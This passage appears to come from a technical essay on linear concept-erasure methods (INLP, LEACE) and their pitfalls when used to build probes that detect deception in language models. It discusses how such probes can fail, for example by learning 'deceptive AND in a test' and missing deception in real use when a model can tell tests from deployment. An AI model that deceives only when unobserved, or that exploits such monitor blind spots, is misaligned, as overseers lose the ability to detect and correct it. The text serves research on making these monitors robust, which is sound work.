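One method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is used in amnesic probing and works by repeatedly training a linear classifier and removing its direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used it in *Null It Out* to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy.

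*LEACE* (2023) describes a method that removes fewer dimensions than INLP. It is based on a theorem that a linear classifier trained in the usual way can't improve on a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. Removing one well-chosen direction is therefore enough for a yes-or-no feature. LEACE uses the removal that changes the activations least. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

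Neither method is designed to remove a combination. In balanced data, the XOR of deception and role-play is equally common with and without role-play, so it doesn't contribute to the difference between the two averages. LEACE therefore leaves the XOR's direction in place, and a probe trained only on responses without role-play can still learn the XOR.

Erasure can still help with false alarms. Suppose a developer applies LEACE using only honest responses, some with role-play and some without. The two groups then have the same average activations, so every linear probe gives them the same average score. Neither role-play nor its XOR with deception can raise the average score of honest responses. The XOR would instead lower the scores of deceptive responses with role-play, so the probe would miss more deception. This follows from the theorem, but there seem to be no published tests of it on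 deception probes.

### When the nuisance feature correlates with deception

Erasure is much less safe when the data are unbalanced. Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier for the nuisance feature may also use features of the target, even when the nuisance feature's own direction is enough for perfect accuracy. Using both can separate the classes by a wider margin, and training tends to increase that margin. Removing the classifier's direction then damages the target and can mix the nuisance feature into what remains.

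They tested this on classifiers that did not use the nuisance feature, so a good method should have left them unchanged. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and INLP removed information about negation words. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every nonzero level of correlation between negation and contradiction, but not when the two were uncorrelated.

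Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where sentence length was the nuisance feature and the two labels agreed on 80 percent of examples, accuracy fell in the seventh round. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length. These results also weaken the case for amnesic probing, because a drop in accuracy after removing a feature doesn't prove the model was using it.

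LEACE does not depend on a trained classifier, but correlation causes a different problem for it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers chest X-rays in which the target was a collapsed lung and the nuisance feature was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without.

An ideal score would average 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for images without one, whether or not there is a tube. It would average 0.88 over images with a tube and 0.11 over the rest, because those are the fractions that show a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube requires these two averages to be equal, so it rules out the ideal score. Any linear score that still detects a collapsed lung after erasure must therefore depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. In the experiment,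 the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis after erasure.

Their remedy is to equalise the averages within each target class. This recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier for collapsed lungs had lost to ordinary LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier adapted INLP similarly, by training the classifier in each round on a single class. For a deception probe, both methods need labelled deceptive responses with and without role-play, and a developer who has those could train the probe on them instead.

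### Removing one direction is not enough

If a deception probe reads an unwanted combination, removing the probe's direction and training again is unlikely to work. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) show why in *Caught in the Act*. They had Qwen models and two DeepSeek variants write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained probes to distinguish the two kinds. They then used INLP to count how many directions they had to remove before a new probe did no better than chance. The number ranged from about 20 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to nearly 100 for the DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B models.

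After each removal, the new probe is trained on the same labels as the old one. If those labels fit both deception and an unwanted combination, the new probe's direction may track the combination too. Removing the whole difference between the class averages would remove the linear signal for the combination, but also the linear signal for deception.

The number of directions removed is not a reliable count of the separate ways a model represents deception. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing one direction, the difference between the averages, protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. INLP may need many rounds partly because each round removes a slightly inaccurate direction. Some of the later directions could also encode other differences between the arguments, such as tone.

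### Features that nobody can vary

Developers can cross only the features they have listed. Collecting examples from many unrelated sources helps with other features, as long as those features vary independently of the label. In 10,000 examples, the correlation between such a feature and the label will typically be about 0.01.

Kumar and colleagues suggest editing individual examples to change the nuisance feature while preserving the meaning of the rest of the text. This is practical for writing style or prompt format but harder for a motive, because a model that no longer has a reason to deceive may stop deceiving.

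Real deceptive examples are also scarce. *The Truth Was Never Gone* acknowledges that its mixed training needs labelled deceptive responses, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. Prompting a model to deceive is a poor substitute, and Boxo and colleagues doubt that arguments written on request capture true deception. Even realistic datasets can be unbalanced. Most positive examples in *AgentDecept* involve falsification, so its combined detector's score is a weaker measure of how well the detector catches concealment and evasive answers.

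Honest examples are much easier to find than deceptive ones, including from real use. Suppose the deceptive examples all come from tests, while the honest ones come from both tests and real use. The data then cover three of the four combinations of "deceptive" and "in a test". The honest examples from real use rule out functions that would flag every honest response there, but two functions still fit the data: "deceptive" and "deceptive AND in a test". A probe that has learned the second would miss all deception in real use, and a developer with no confirmed cases of deception from real use could not detect this. More realistic tests would reduce the risk, because a model can't combine deception with "in a test" if it can't distinguish tests from real use.
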